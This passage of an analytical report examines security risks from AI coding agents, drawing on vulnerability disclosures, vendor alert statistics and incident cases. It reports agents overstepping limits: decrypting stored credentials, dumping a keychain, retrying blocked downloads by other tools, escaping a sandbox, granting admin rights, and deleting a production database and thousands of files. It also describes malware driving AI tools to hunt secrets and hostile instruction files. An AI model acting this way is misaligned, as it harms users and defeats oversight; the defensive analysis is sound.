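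The dispute over dates is harder to settle. Anthropic later told Wiz that a warning about such files had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and says the warning appears from version 2.1.173 onwards. Both could be right if the first warning did not cover the case Wiz tested, but neither company has said so.

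The Wiz finding is fairly encouraging for endpoint detection. The prompt concealed the real file, but the operating system still had to write to it, and a sensor can record that write. Wiz says its sensor raises one alert when a downloaded project creates a link to a sensitive file and another when any program changes the file that controls remote logins. It says the sensor can also raise the severity when a coding agent is responsible. Wiz is describing its own product and gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Still, a coding agent seldom has a good reason to change who may log in to a laptop, so an alert about such a change should be more informative than one about an agent starting a shell.

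The simple fix for the plugin flaw is to check which version arrived and stop if it is not the one requested. Anthropic made this change in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI made it in Codex 0.146.0. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Microsoft had not fixed GitHub Copilot by 21 September, and that Google declined to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program. AIR says customers of its own plugin marketplace and filter were not affected, a claim that also promotes those products.

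Even a company that had reviewed a plugin and found nothing wrong could have ended up with different code. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the replacement could arrive without any action by the user. The download itself could look like a routine update to an EDR sensor.

### How far disclosures count as evidence

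A disclosure is strong evidence that a weakness existed in a particular version, because other people can repeat the test on that version and a vendor that issues a fix has in effect confirmed the result. But the evidence dates quickly. The API key flaw affected Claude Code versions before 2.0.65, according to HackerNoon (2026), so a security team reading about it today mainly needs to know whether any laptop still runs a version that old.

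Counting CVEs is a poor way to compare products or measure the overall risk. TechRadar notes that one of Check Point's three flaws had no CVE. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found neither a CVE nor a vendor advisory for the plugin flaw in late September, and the release notes for the repaired version of Claude Code did not mention it. The makers of OpenCode, another coding agent, fixed a critical flaw without warning users, as the security company Pillar Security complained in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026). A product may therefore have few CVEs because its vendor does not disclose flaws, or many because someone searched hard for them, as Marzouk did for six months.

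The disclosures also do not show how often attackers used these flaws. OffSeq's *Caught in the Hook*, an entry in a threat database, listed CVE-2025-59536 as not known to be exploited on 5 November 2026, thirteen months after its publication. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the Wiz finding. This is somewhat reassuring, but an investigator who found stolen credentials on a laptop might never connect them to a settings file the agent had read weeks earlier.

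Trent writes that malware from the self-spreading Shai-Hulud family has added hooks to Claude Code's settings so that it runs again whenever a session starts. Anthropic's repairs to the trust dialog would not necessarily help, because the malware is already on the machine and the hook works as designed.

Pillar Security describes a campaign that replaced a project's instructions for Claude Code with hostile ones. Within 82 seconds, Claude Code had refused to follow them. It was reviewing code automatically in a build pipeline, not working on a developer's laptop. Still, the case shows that an agent can refuse hostile instructions in a file an attacker controls, whereas a hook gives it no chance to refuse.

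Researchers could separately test whether EDR would have missed the attacks. They could install a vulnerable version of Claude Code on machines running different EDR products, exploit the flaw, and compare what each product logged and blocked and which alerts reached an analyst. Vanunu would need such a result to support his wider argument about endpoint security. The test would also have to include ordinary projects with harmless hooks, to measure false alarms.

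## Alert counts: what endpoint products recorded when agents ran

False alarms are the easier part of such a test to observe, because developers who use agents trigger them during ordinary work. In the summer of 2026, two security companies published figures from their customers. Sophos counted the machines on which agents had triggered rules in its endpoint product. Intezer, which sells software that investigates alerts, counted the alerts that reached its customers' SOCs.

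### A week of Windows machines

Sophos used seven days of Windows data from June 2026. It selected cases where a rule fired on activity that an agent had started, directly or through other programs, and counted machines instead of events. An agent that sets off one rule fifty times on one laptop therefore adds only one to that rule's count.

Among the rules that block, credential access made up 56.2% of the hits and execution 28.8%. Another 4.1% came from a feature that had stopped agents from running programs with a low reputation score, and Sophos found nothing malicious among those it examined. Among the silent rules, evasion (hiding from security software) made up 38.5% of the hits, command and control (communicating with an attacker's server) 34.0% and execution 11.1%. Sophos explains that agents make network calls, start other programs and write command lines in ways that overlap with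 attackers' methods.

These shares depend on Sophos' settings as well as on what agents do. Decrypting saved passwords is less likely to have an innocent explanation than making an unusual network call, so credential access leads the blocked list partly because Sophos chose to block it. The figures don't measure how much of their time agents spend looking for passwords.

One rule accounted for 42.6% of the blocked credential access. It fires when a program uses Windows' built-in encryption service to unlock login data saved in a browser. Sophos traced one example to GStack, a widely used collection of skills for coding agents. GStack's browsing skill, which lets an agent operate a browser, ran a script that decrypted the browser's stored data, presumably so the agent could use sites where the developer was already logged in. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but still thinks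 the rule was right to fire.

In a second example, which is harder to dismiss as harmless, Claude Code closed the developer's browser, ran a script that read the browser's credential store and then listed the logins held in Windows' credential manager. It was running in permission-bypass mode, so nobody had approved these steps individually. Sophos writes that the last step alone would have been enough to get one of its analysts on a call.

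In the third, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official Python website. It used a tool built into Windows that attackers also use to fetch malware, and Sophos blocked the command. Codex repeated the command with small changes, and about ten minutes later it switched to another built-in tool, which a different rule blocked. Security analysts have long treated this kind of switching as a sign of a human attacker, since a simple malicious script stops when it fails. An agent handles a block like any other error and looks for another way to finish the task. Blocking can therefore generate further alerts and may lead the agent to a method that no rule covers.

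Some of the other hits came from old rules. One, written more than five years earlier, detects a way of formatting text that attackers use to disguise PowerShell commands. Agents format their commands similarly, and Sophos has already adjusted the rule. In another case, Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder. The file's name suggested an ordinary application, but Sophos did not have the script's contents and could not determine its purpose.

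Sophos concludes that its rules are "working exactly as designed". That is fair, because the agents did try to decrypt browser data and write a startup file. But it does not help an analyst who needs to know whether an attacker was responsible, and another company could accurately call the same alerts noise. Alerts like these were common before coding agents. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) cites measurements from a SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, while 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a business reason.

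### The missing total

A false-alarm rate cannot be calculated from Sophos' alert counts because Sophos does not say how many of the machines it monitored were running agents. Its *AI Security 2026* (2026) gives a customer base of more than 625,000 organisations, but many of them may have no developers.

The published percentages could come from very small numbers. The shares for blocking rules would fit a total of 73, with 41 hits for credential access, 21 for execution and three for the reputation feature. The silent shares would fit a total of 244. The breakdown of credential rules would fit a total of 47, in which case the leading rule fired on 20 machines, few enough that one popular skill could explain most of them. The real totals may be far larger, and the alert rate also depends on how many machines the data covered. If agents set off blocking rules on 73 machines out of 1,000, the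 weekly rate is 7.3%, which would be a serious nuisance for a security team. If it was 73 out of 100,000, the rate is below 0.1% and the team would hardly notice.

Even if the rate were known, it would need to be compared with the rate for developers who don't use agents, since they also run scripts and download tools. Sophos does not report how often the same rules fire on those developers' machines. It says that rules which used to fire almost exclusively on malicious activity now also fire on harmless agents, but it gives no earlier figures. It describes the shift as "not large yet" and its analysis as a first pass. The Hacker News also cautions that one week of data from one vendor's customers does not cover the whole industry.

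### Intezer's 73,000 alerts

In Intezer's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from numerous companies and found that about 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. Fishbein sorted these into three groups. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Meaning | Share | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a rule | 94.1% | 68,700 |
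| Risk | A genuine exposure without a compromise | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise or attack | 0.02% | 15 |

There were about 16 noise alerts for every alert about a genuine risk, and about 4,600 for every real attack. The second ratio is imprecise because Intezer rounded the percentage of alerts that were real attacks to 0.02%. Anything from 11 to 18 attacks would round to that figure, so the ratio could be between roughly 3,800 and 6,200.

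None of the confirmed attacks was carried out by an organisation's own agent. The attacks that Fishbein describes as real were mostly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies, such as a false invoice for a contract with Anthropic and an invitation to a fake Google advertising programme. Alerts that seemed to show an agent stealing passwords or giving an outsider control of a machine turned out to be developers' legitimate work or faulty detections. The 4,600 to 1 ratio therefore mostly compares false alarms set off by agents with emails that involved no agent, and the data cannot be used to estimate how likely an alert about an agent is to be real.

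The low share of attacks, 0.02%, is also not unique to AI. Dhananjeyan and U cite a slightly lower share, 0.01%, for a SOC's alerts in general, although the two studies define an attack differently. The apparent severity of many false alarms in Intezer's data is more striking. The genuine, validly signed installer for Anthropic's desktop application set off a rule named "Ransomware Operations detected" at several customers. Another rule reported a possible remote-control connection when Codex had started a local Python program and looked for a free port on the same machine.

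A single rule at a single customer produced 55% of all alerts with a "critical" verdict. The rule flagged the use of a Windows tool for unpacking files as an attacker moving tools between computers, when a developer's agent was actually setting up a command-line environment. Because Intezer counts alerts, one repetitive setup can dominate a category. Sophos' method of counting machines would have prevented this, but it would also have hidden how much work the rule made for analysts.

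Such concentration is common in SOCs. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined a SOC with about 290,000 network detection rules, including about 9,000 treated as informational. Only 791 of the others fired during the study, and a minority of those caused much of the unnecessary work. A security team may therefore be able to remove a large part of its agent noise by correcting a handful of rules. It also means that "55% of critical alerts were false" would be a poor prediction for any other company.

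### The exposures among the noise

The 4,200 risk alerts deserve more attention than the 15 attacks because they do concern agents. In one case, an agent needed a single access token from the macOS keychain, which stores a user's passwords and keys. It wrote the keychain's entire contents to a temporary file, briefly exposing every secret. In another, an AI code editor opened a reverse tunnel from a developer's computer to the public internet, using the developer's own account with a tunnelling service. Both agents were doing what someone had asked, but other programs might have read the file and outsiders might have used the tunnel.

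The boundary between the groups is uncertain. Cursor, apparently while debugging, copied the memory of a running process by a method that attackers use to extract passwords. Fishbein discusses this case under real attacks, but also says that it created a serious risk and that no attack came from an organisation's own agent, so it would fit better under risk. GStack's decryption of browser passwords could count as noise, because the work was legitimate, or as risk, because it exposed credentials. If a tenth of Intezer's noise belonged under risk instead, the ratio of noise to risk would drop from 16:1 to less than 6:1.

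Fishbein calls permission-bypass mode the main risk, because an agent that has stopped asking for approval will also run malicious code without asking. Agents in this mode were also the largest source of false positives. In every sample Intezer examined, the developer was doing legitimate work. Between 77% and 99% of the alerts from the noisiest rules were benign, except for a rule that detects ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades someone to run a harmful command. Only 37% of that rule's alerts were benign, because it fired on agents in bypass mode. How useful those alerts are depends on whether the SOC wants to find attackers or developers who have switched off a safeguard.

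### How far Intezer's split can be trusted

Intezer's software automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts (about 59,600), escalated 5.4% (about 3,900) to an analyst, and flagged the rest for follow-up. Fishbein classified slightly more than 4,200 alerts as risks or attacks, so even if every escalated alert was one of them, about 300 others were not escalated. The software classified only 79.8% of the alerts as benign, which leaves at least 10,000 that Fishbein counted as noise but the software did not classify as benign.

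Fishbein does not say how many of the 73,000 alerts a person examined. According to The Hacker News (2026), Intezer puts its product's accuracy at 98%, based on a separate set of 25 million alerts. At that accuracy, about 1,460 of the 73,000 verdicts would be wrong, nearly a hundred times the number of attacks found. Most of those errors might be harmless alerts that the software judged too severely, but if even a few dozen were attacks it missed, the true number of attacks would be several times larger than reported. Noise would still be by far the largest group, but the 0.02% figure for attacks might change.

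The counts leave out attacks that raised no alert. The API key theft that Check Point demonstrated needed only a connection to an unusual address, so it might never have entered such a dataset. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* makes a related argument about alerts that nobody investigates. In more than 1.6% of its live endpoint scans, Intezer found malicious code running in memory after the EDR product had reported the threat as resolved, and many of these cases had begun with low-severity alerts. Intezer has a commercial interest in both arguments, because companies that have too many alerts or ignore them are potential customers for software that investigates every alert. This interest does not make the counts wrong, but outsiders cannot check them from what Intezer has published.

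Sophos' casework partly supports Intezer's findings. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* confirmed 34 cases of adversarial AI activity and added four from other investigations. In 30 of the 38, attackers had imitated AI software, most often Claude. The review found no confirmed case of an agent running an attack with little human involvement. In two cases, however, a malicious package had run on a customer's computer, and Sophos could not determine whether a person or an agent had installed it. A count of confirmed attacks through agents would omit such cases even if an agent had installed the package.

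The 73,000 alerts cover phishing emails, application installers, employees connecting ChatGPT to company accounts and uploads to AI services, as well as coding agents. Coding agents dominate, according to Fishbein, but no published figure separates them from the rest, so it is impossible to calculate the number of alerts per agent or per developer.

### How fast the alerts are growing

Fishbein reports an increase of 685% between February and June 2026, which is nearly eightfold, or an average of about 67% a month. The article applies the figure to these alerts' share of all alerts in one place and to their number in another. The difference matters because Intezer gained customers during the study, which would raise the number even if nothing changed at any one company.

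The article's conclusion gives another figure, an 18-fold increase in six months, without explaining it. Growth of 67% a month would produce a 13-fold increase in five months and a 22-fold increase in six, so the two figures could describe the same trend over different periods. But Fishbein chose February to June because reporting across regions was stable in those months. A longer period would presumably include months when it was not, so the 685% figure is safer. Neither figure supports the article's remark that the volume is "doubling and tripling month over month".

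Wider use of agents or new detection rules would produce the increase even if agents behaved no more alarmingly than before. On 27 February, Elastic (2026), another security company, added a rule that raised a critical alert whenever its endpoint product flagged almost anything that an agent had started. If customers of other vendors received similar rules that spring, some of the growth reflects closer monitoring. AI-related alerts were still a small share of a SOC's work in mid-2026. They averaged 0.43% of all alerts over the whole period, though the share in June must already have been higher. If the number of other alerts stayed the same, AI-related alerts would have to grow about 230-fold from that average to match them.

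### Tuning a rule or leaving it loud

Fishbein's first recommendation is to tune the old rules that fire at high severity on routine agent work. Tuning usually means adding an exclusion, a condition under which the rule no longer fires. Sophos would tune some rules and keep others, because decrypting browser passwords is risky whether a person or an agent does it. The Hacker News says a SOC can narrow the rules about running and downloading programs when the parent process is a known agent, the files are in the agent's workspace or the download comes from a reputable site. It says rules about credentials should stay as they are.

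Elastic is more reluctant to suppress alerts. After reconstructing a session in which Claude Code had opened tunnels and made them persistent, it advised analysts not to close such alerts automatically just because the parent process was a trusted agent. It suggested using the many minor alerts about agents starting programs only as background until secrets, tunnels or persistence appear. Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* follows this approach, covering agents that open credential files, private keys or browser data.

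Fishbein also wants SOCs to search for tunnels and bypass mode, so the two sides are closer than they seem. They differ mainly over how much harm a mistake would do. An exclusion that is too broad hides an attack, because a hijacked agent has the same parent process, signature and workspace as a harmless one. A rule that fires too often takes up the attention an analyst would need to notice the keychain file.

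*FP* (short for false positive), a customer's post on the forum of the security company Rapid7, describes one such decision. A high-priority rule for disguised PowerShell commands fired whenever Claude Code checked which versions of Python were installed. The customer added an exclusion for any command line containing a piece of text that Claude Code puts in its commands. They considered also requiring that Claude Code be the parent process, but decided that the text was enough and called the exclusion "zero-risk". The exclusion does carry a risk, because any program can avoid the alert by putting that text in its own command line. Requiring the parent process as well would close that gap, but a hijacked agent could still run disguised commands without setting off the rule.

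Exclusions also tend to stay in place. Dhananjeyan and U studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many security products draw on. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions on the only rule for an attack technique lasted as long as those on rules for techniques that many other rules also covered. This is probably because people review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing.

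A program without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location, as long as it had the right name. Only 18.4% both named a specific file and required privileged access, and Dhananjeyan and U would leave these alone. They would first review the 12.3% that were broad and open to any program, and they suggest giving each exclusion an expiry date. SigmaHQ's maintainers write for many organisations, so a company's own SOC may behave differently. But expiry dates suit exclusions for coding agents particularly well, because the agents' commands can change with any update.

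Companies can also test a rule before it blocks anything. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes Microsoft's advice that a company run each policy in record-only mode for 30 days, add exclusions for its normal applications and then turn on blocking. If agent alerts grow by 67% a month, as Intezer's figures imply, a 30-day baseline will be out of date soon after it ends.

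Elastic's own rule has become harder to trigger. In February, it needed only one alert beneath an agent, with four detections excluded. By 25 November, it required at least two different detections beneath the same agent and excluded nine (Elastic, 2026). The combined alert is still rated critical, and the exclusions only stop those detections from counting towards it. Requiring two detections removes isolated false alarms, but would not reliably distinguish harmful activity from an agent's persistence. Codex's harmless download set off two different Sophos rules within seconds, whereas copying a whole keychain is a single action and might set off only one.

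A SOC could instead rank alerts and let analysts work down the list. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight sets of alerts from one company network and four test environments. The method scores an alert higher if its rule is severe or rarely fires, if many alerts or many kinds of alert occur close together, and if the alerts follow no regular schedule. On average, it ranked a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone.

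If those averages held for Intezer's 68,700 noise alerts, the number ranked above a typical attack would fall from about 19,200 to about 5,500, which is still a long list. Agents might also make the method less accurate, because an agent working through a failed installation produces many different alerts in a short time and on no schedule, and the method scores that pattern as dangerous.

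## Case reports: single sessions, accidents and attacks

Elastic reconstructed four days of July 2026 activity on one Mac from endpoint records but could not determine whether it was a developer's work or an intrusion. A ranking by the number and variety of alerts would probably have put the Mac near the top of an analyst's list. Counts like those from Sophos and Intezer reduce such a session to a few entries in a few categories, while a case report keeps the order of events and sometimes also records what the user asked the agent to do and the consequences of its actions.

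### Four days on a developer's Mac

Two separate searches led Elastic's analysts to the Mac on 23 July. One began with a domain with a bad reputation, the other with a group of behavioural alerts. The analysts then checked earlier records and found that alerts had started three days before.

| Date | Activity on the Mac | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | VPN and tunnelling programs appeared | Malicious files; programs surveying the machine |
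| 21 July | A Python script contacted an analytics service; a standard system utility wrote to Claude Code's saved memory for a project | Suspicious script with a network connection |
| 22 July | AI tools started many more programs than before | A surge in a minor rule that tracks programs started by AI tools |
| 23 July | A Claude Code session logged in to a web address, opened a reverse tunnel and installed background jobs | Unusual connections (two rules); process discovery; persistence through an AI tool; a malicious-file alert for another tunnelling program |

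On 23 July, Claude Code was running with a permission-bypass option, so it needed fewer approvals. A shell running under it repeatedly contacted a login page at a temporary public address until the page responded. The shell then sent a username and password and requested a summary of spending figures. The same session used a free Cloudflare service to open a reverse tunnel, an outbound connection that lets outsiders reach a service on a computer behind a firewall. It also installed background jobs that macOS starts automatically. One ran every minute to check that the public login page still worked.

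All of this could be an intrusion. The shell sent a password to an anonymous, short-lived address, and its repeated attempts resembled malware checking in with its controller. The tunnel gave outsiders a way in, and the background jobs would have kept it open after a restart. The script also contained status messages in Russian.

The activity could also have come from a developer who kept an advertising dashboard on a laptop and wanted to reach it from elsewhere. The agent would then have published the dashboard, logged in to test the public link and set up jobs to keep it running. This explanation fits more of the details. The background jobs shared a naming pattern that identified a vendor and an application, the figures concerned spending and advertisements, and the Russian word just meant "check". But an intruder could have chosen those names, and might also have wanted the figures.

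More alerts of the same kind would not have settled the question. The reputation services flagged the tunnel providers because attackers abuse them, but developers also use these free tunnels. The sensor had not captured the full command that opened the tunnel, so Elastic had to reconstruct what such a command normally looks like. Each rule that fired correctly identified part of the sequence, but no rule covered all of it.

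Knowing what the developer had asked Claude Code to do would probably have settled the question. An analyst could have looked for the request in Claude Code's session file or asked the developer. Elastic's article mentions neither step, so the case shows the limits of endpoint records alone, not of a full investigation.

Elastic reports no loss, but under either reading the recorded command lines contained a password and a local application was reachable from the internet. A proxy rule blocking free tunnelling services could have prevented the internet exposure without anyone having to decide what the session was for. A permission prompt might also have helped, although a developer who wanted the dashboard online would presumably have approved it.

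Elastic also describes three shorter cases on other machines, without giving a final verdict on any of them. In one, Claude Code used Apple's signed tools to write a script to a temporary folder and run it. In another, a Cursor session tried to extract decrypted passwords from the macOS keychain, apparently in search of logins for a project-tracking service and for MCP servers, and the endpoint software blocked it. In the last, Claude Code, running in permission-bypass mode, downloaded an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection. It then tried to remove the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files and to give the program a new signature.

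### The attack through Nx

In August 2025, attackers targeted users of Nx, a tool for building large software projects that developers install about six million times a week. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* is Nx's own account of the attack. The attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated workflows to steal the token Nx used to publish its packages. On 26 August, they used the token to publish malicious versions on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Installing one of these versions ran a script that searched the computer for sensitive data and uploaded what it found to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

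The script also looked for command-line AI tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon and prompted them to find files worth stealing. StepSecurity, a software security company, calls this the first known case of malware using developers' AI tools in this way. The malware was already running with the developer's permissions and started the tools itself, unlike in a prompt injection.

Two security companies analysed copies of the data that the attack exposed on GitHub. The figures in the table come from Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* and GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025).

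| Measure | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the first leak | More than 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories containing a secret |
| Secrets in the first leak | More than 2,000, all verified | 2,349, about half still valid |
| Victims with an AI tool installed | About 50% | 33% |
| Success of the AI search | Data stolen in under a quarter of cases | Requested file list written on 95 of 366 systems (26%) |
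| Private repositories later made public | More than 6,700 | 10,767 |

The companies worked from different samples and counted different things, which may explain some of the gaps. For example, one victim could have several repositories because the script created a new one when it ran again. The two analyses roughly agree on the AI tools' success rate.

The AI search added little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in about 20,000 files stolen with the tools' help. The script's ordinary code collected access tokens directly, including at least a GitHub token from every victim in the first leak. Some AI tools lacked working credentials or paid credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default restriction to the project folder blocked almost a quarter of the attempts to use it. In some cases Claude Code would not enter permission-bypass mode because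 the user had never accepted it. Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Claude's refusal rate is too low for a company to rely on, and it applies to the models of August 2025.

People had several chances to notice the attack. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, a researcher publicly pointed out the workflow flaw on 21 August, hours after it entered the project. Nx tried to undo the change the next day, but the vulnerable workflow remained accessible, and the attackers used it on 24 August. The first public warning about the packages came about two hours after the first malicious version was released, and the packages stayed available for four hours. They lacked the signature that links a package to the system that built it. This helped Nx recognise them as false, but npm still let people install unsigned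 packages.

Most affected companies learned of the attack much later. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said this was their first sign of trouble, so any endpoint software they had did not lead them to the theft. Wiz does not say how many of the affected computers had EDR, and much of the evidence was in employees' GitHub accounts, outside their employers' logs, so this does not prove that the sensors missed the theft. The upload would also have been hard to pick out with a web proxy, because developers send code to GitHub all day.

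The process tree might have offered a better clue, because in this attack the package manager's installation script started the coding agent. Agents often start package managers, so a rule for the unusual reverse order would probably fire on fewer harmless sessions than a rule for agents installing software. Neither Wiz nor GitGuardian tested a rule for the reverse order.

Removing the stolen data quickly did little to stop further damage. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories. On 28 August, the attackers began using such tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitHub cancelled most of the tokens over the next two days, leaving about 5% valid. Cancelling them on the first day could have prevented much of the second leak. Attackers can also move quickly beyond source code. Google Cloud describes an intrusion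 in which attackers went from a compromised npm package to full administrator rights over an Amazon cloud account in less than 72 hours.

Nx has since stopped using a stored token to publish. The registry now checks that each release comes from Nx's build system, and a person must approve it using two-factor authentication. Strumpflohner advises developers to keep fewer unprotected secrets on their machines, which would limit the damage from both ordinary malware and a misused agent.

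### Three actions that a classifier stopped

Agents also take harmful actions with no attacker involved. Anthropic describes three cases inside the company in which auto mode's classifier stopped Claude. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of software containers on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Asked to set up read-only access to billing information, it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic says Claude then either found a safer approach or checked with the user.

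The billing case shows why it helps a monitor to see the user's request. Granting an administrator role is a legitimate operation, and the agent had the authority to do it. The grant was excessive only because the user had asked for much less. A sensor on the laptop would have recorded at most a command to a cloud service, and the cloud provider's log would have contained a valid change to an account's permissions.

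Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists earlier incidents at the company that went further: agents deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database, which a live service depends on. Anthropic classes these as overeager behaviour, in which an agent pursues the user's goal by means the user would not approve. It distinguishes this from an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. A monitor can often tell from the user's request that an agent has gone too far, but to catch a mistake about a folder or database, it also needs accurate information about the target.

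Anthropic describes each near miss in only a sentence or two, without dates, and published them to explain why it was making auto mode the default. These incidents show that a capable agent can attempt such actions inside a company that knows the product well, but controlled tests are needed to find out what the classifier let through.

### A production database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database when Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted it with a single request to the company's hosting provider, Railway. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the accident to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane) that the agent had also deleted the backups stored with the database. According to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's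 entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task and did not ask for confirmation. The outage lasted more than 30 hours.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine. The token was valid for everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. Railway's servers could not distinguish the agent's request to delete the storage from one sent by an ordinary deployment script, and they carried it out at once. A person who deleted the same storage through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

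The backups had only appeared to be gone, and Railway later recovered all the data. It has since added the 48-hour delay to requests sent by programs, which addresses the most damaging part of the accident whether the next such request comes from an agent, a faulty script or a thief. A narrower token that did not cover the production database would also have helped. Abdelwahab acknowledges that Railway's design made the broadest token the easiest to create.

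The two companies' accounts agree on the token, the request and the deletion, but the agent's reasons are less certain. Futurism, a technology news site, cautions that Crane's version relies heavily on the explanation the agent gave afterwards. A language model can produce a plausible explanation that does not match what led to the action, so the agent's apology is weak evidence about the cause.

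EDR could have recorded the command on the developer's laptop, including the hosting provider's address. That record would have helped investigators, but an analyst could not have responded to an alert within nine seconds. The protection had to be in place beforehand, either as a block on the laptop or as a delay at Railway.

### A clean-up that followed the wrong folders

In September 2026, a developer using Claude Code on a Windows computer lost files, apparently through an honest mistake. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) and InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reported the case from the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. The developer had asked the agent to copy some files, then repair and test the copies without touching the originals. Ten of the project's eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy.

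That copy contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files elsewhere on the computer. While clearing out the old copy, Claude Code followed the pointers and deleted what it found there. InternetUA reports that about 55,550 files were deleted, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted and the other 48,218 were working files. The deletion took less than two minutes.

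A security rule that counted deletions could have stopped the process partway, but it would also have interrupted many ordinary clean-ups, since even the correct version of this task involved deleting thousands of files. The request alone would not have revealed the error, because the developer had asked for a rebuild and clearing out the old copy was a reasonable first step. A monitor would have had to check where each folder pointed. Wiz's attack on six coding assistants also relied on a difference between a file's apparent and real location, but here nobody had planted the pointers to deceive the agent.

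The agent detected the damage before the developer did and told him to stop and read its message. By then it had also destroyed much of the project's Git repository, the store of earlier versions that developers use to recover from mistakes. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. Other Reddit users pointed out that regularly sending the repository to another server would have kept a copy out of the agent's reach. A sandbox that checked where the pointers led and allowed deletion only inside the test folder could have prevented the loss.

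### Why cases do not give a rate

These accidents became known because they were dramatic and somebody chose to describe them. The Reddit post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, partly because the agent's message was unusually frank. A developer who quickly restores a lost folder from a backup has little reason to write about it, and a company that loses customer data may have good reasons to keep it private.

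A further problem with users' complaints is that the cause is often uncertain. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one contributor reports that a friend's Documents folder on a Mac emptied on 22 September 2026, the day the friend first used Codex, and that the full-access option was off. The timing alone does not establish that Codex was responsible. If Codex did delete the files with full access off, its sandbox failed or did not cover the action, which would be more serious than an accident in full-access mode.

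Even a large collection of verified accidents would not show how often agent sessions go wrong, because it would not include the total number of sessions. Sophos' alert counts also lack a total to compare them with. Ten serious losses a week would fill the technology news whether developers ran ten million sessions that week or 100,000, but the risk per session would be a hundred times higher with 100,000.

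The Nx data include some totals, such as the 366 systems on which the malware tried to use an AI tool. These help estimate how often the tools complied once the malware was running. They do not show how often developers encounter such malware, and Wiz notes that an unknown number of other machines may have run it without uploading anything. Elastic's cases are biased towards conspicuous activity, because its analysts found the Mac through alerts and a suspicious domain. They would not have noticed a session that set off no rules and contacted only familiar sites, however much harm it did.

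## Developers' accounts of what failed: sandboxes, virtual machines and network filters

Containment, which means limiting what an agent can reach, works even when no alert goes off, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the harm in time. In May 2026, Anthropic described how it contains its agents and where its defences had failed. The company chose which failures to publish, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate them, and it explained the causes in enough detail for other developers to look for the same weaknesses.

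Permission prompts and classifiers both let some harmful actions through, and more capable models reach goals in ways that nobody thought to block. According to Anthropic, Claude has "helpfully" escaped from a sandbox to complete a task. The limits on an agent's access therefore have to hold whatever the model tries to do.

### Claude Code's sandbox, step by step

Claude Code's sandbox is off until a user or administrator turns it on, according to Anthropic's current documentation. When it is on, Claude Code runs each shell command under restrictions, using Seatbelt (part of macOS) or a program called bubblewrap on Linux. The operating system then blocks the command from writing anywhere except the working folder, a temporary folder and any folder the developer has added.

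Unlike a permission prompt or a classifier, the operating system checks what a command does while it runs, so the sandbox's limits hold even when the command does more than its name suggests. Any programs the command starts inherit the same limits. If an agent installs a package, for example, the package's installation script also runs inside the sandbox, even though the agent's command did not mention it.

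The sandbox also protects some files inside the working folder, including Git hooks and Claude Code's settings. Without this protection, a sandboxed command could add a hook that Claude Code or Git might later run outside the sandbox.

Claude Code limits network access with a proxy, a separate program that it runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox. A sandboxed command has no direct route to the internet and has to go through the proxy, which checks the requested hostname against a list of allowed domains and then opens or refuses the connection. The command cannot switch the proxy off, but it may be able to get past the check by supplying a false hostname.

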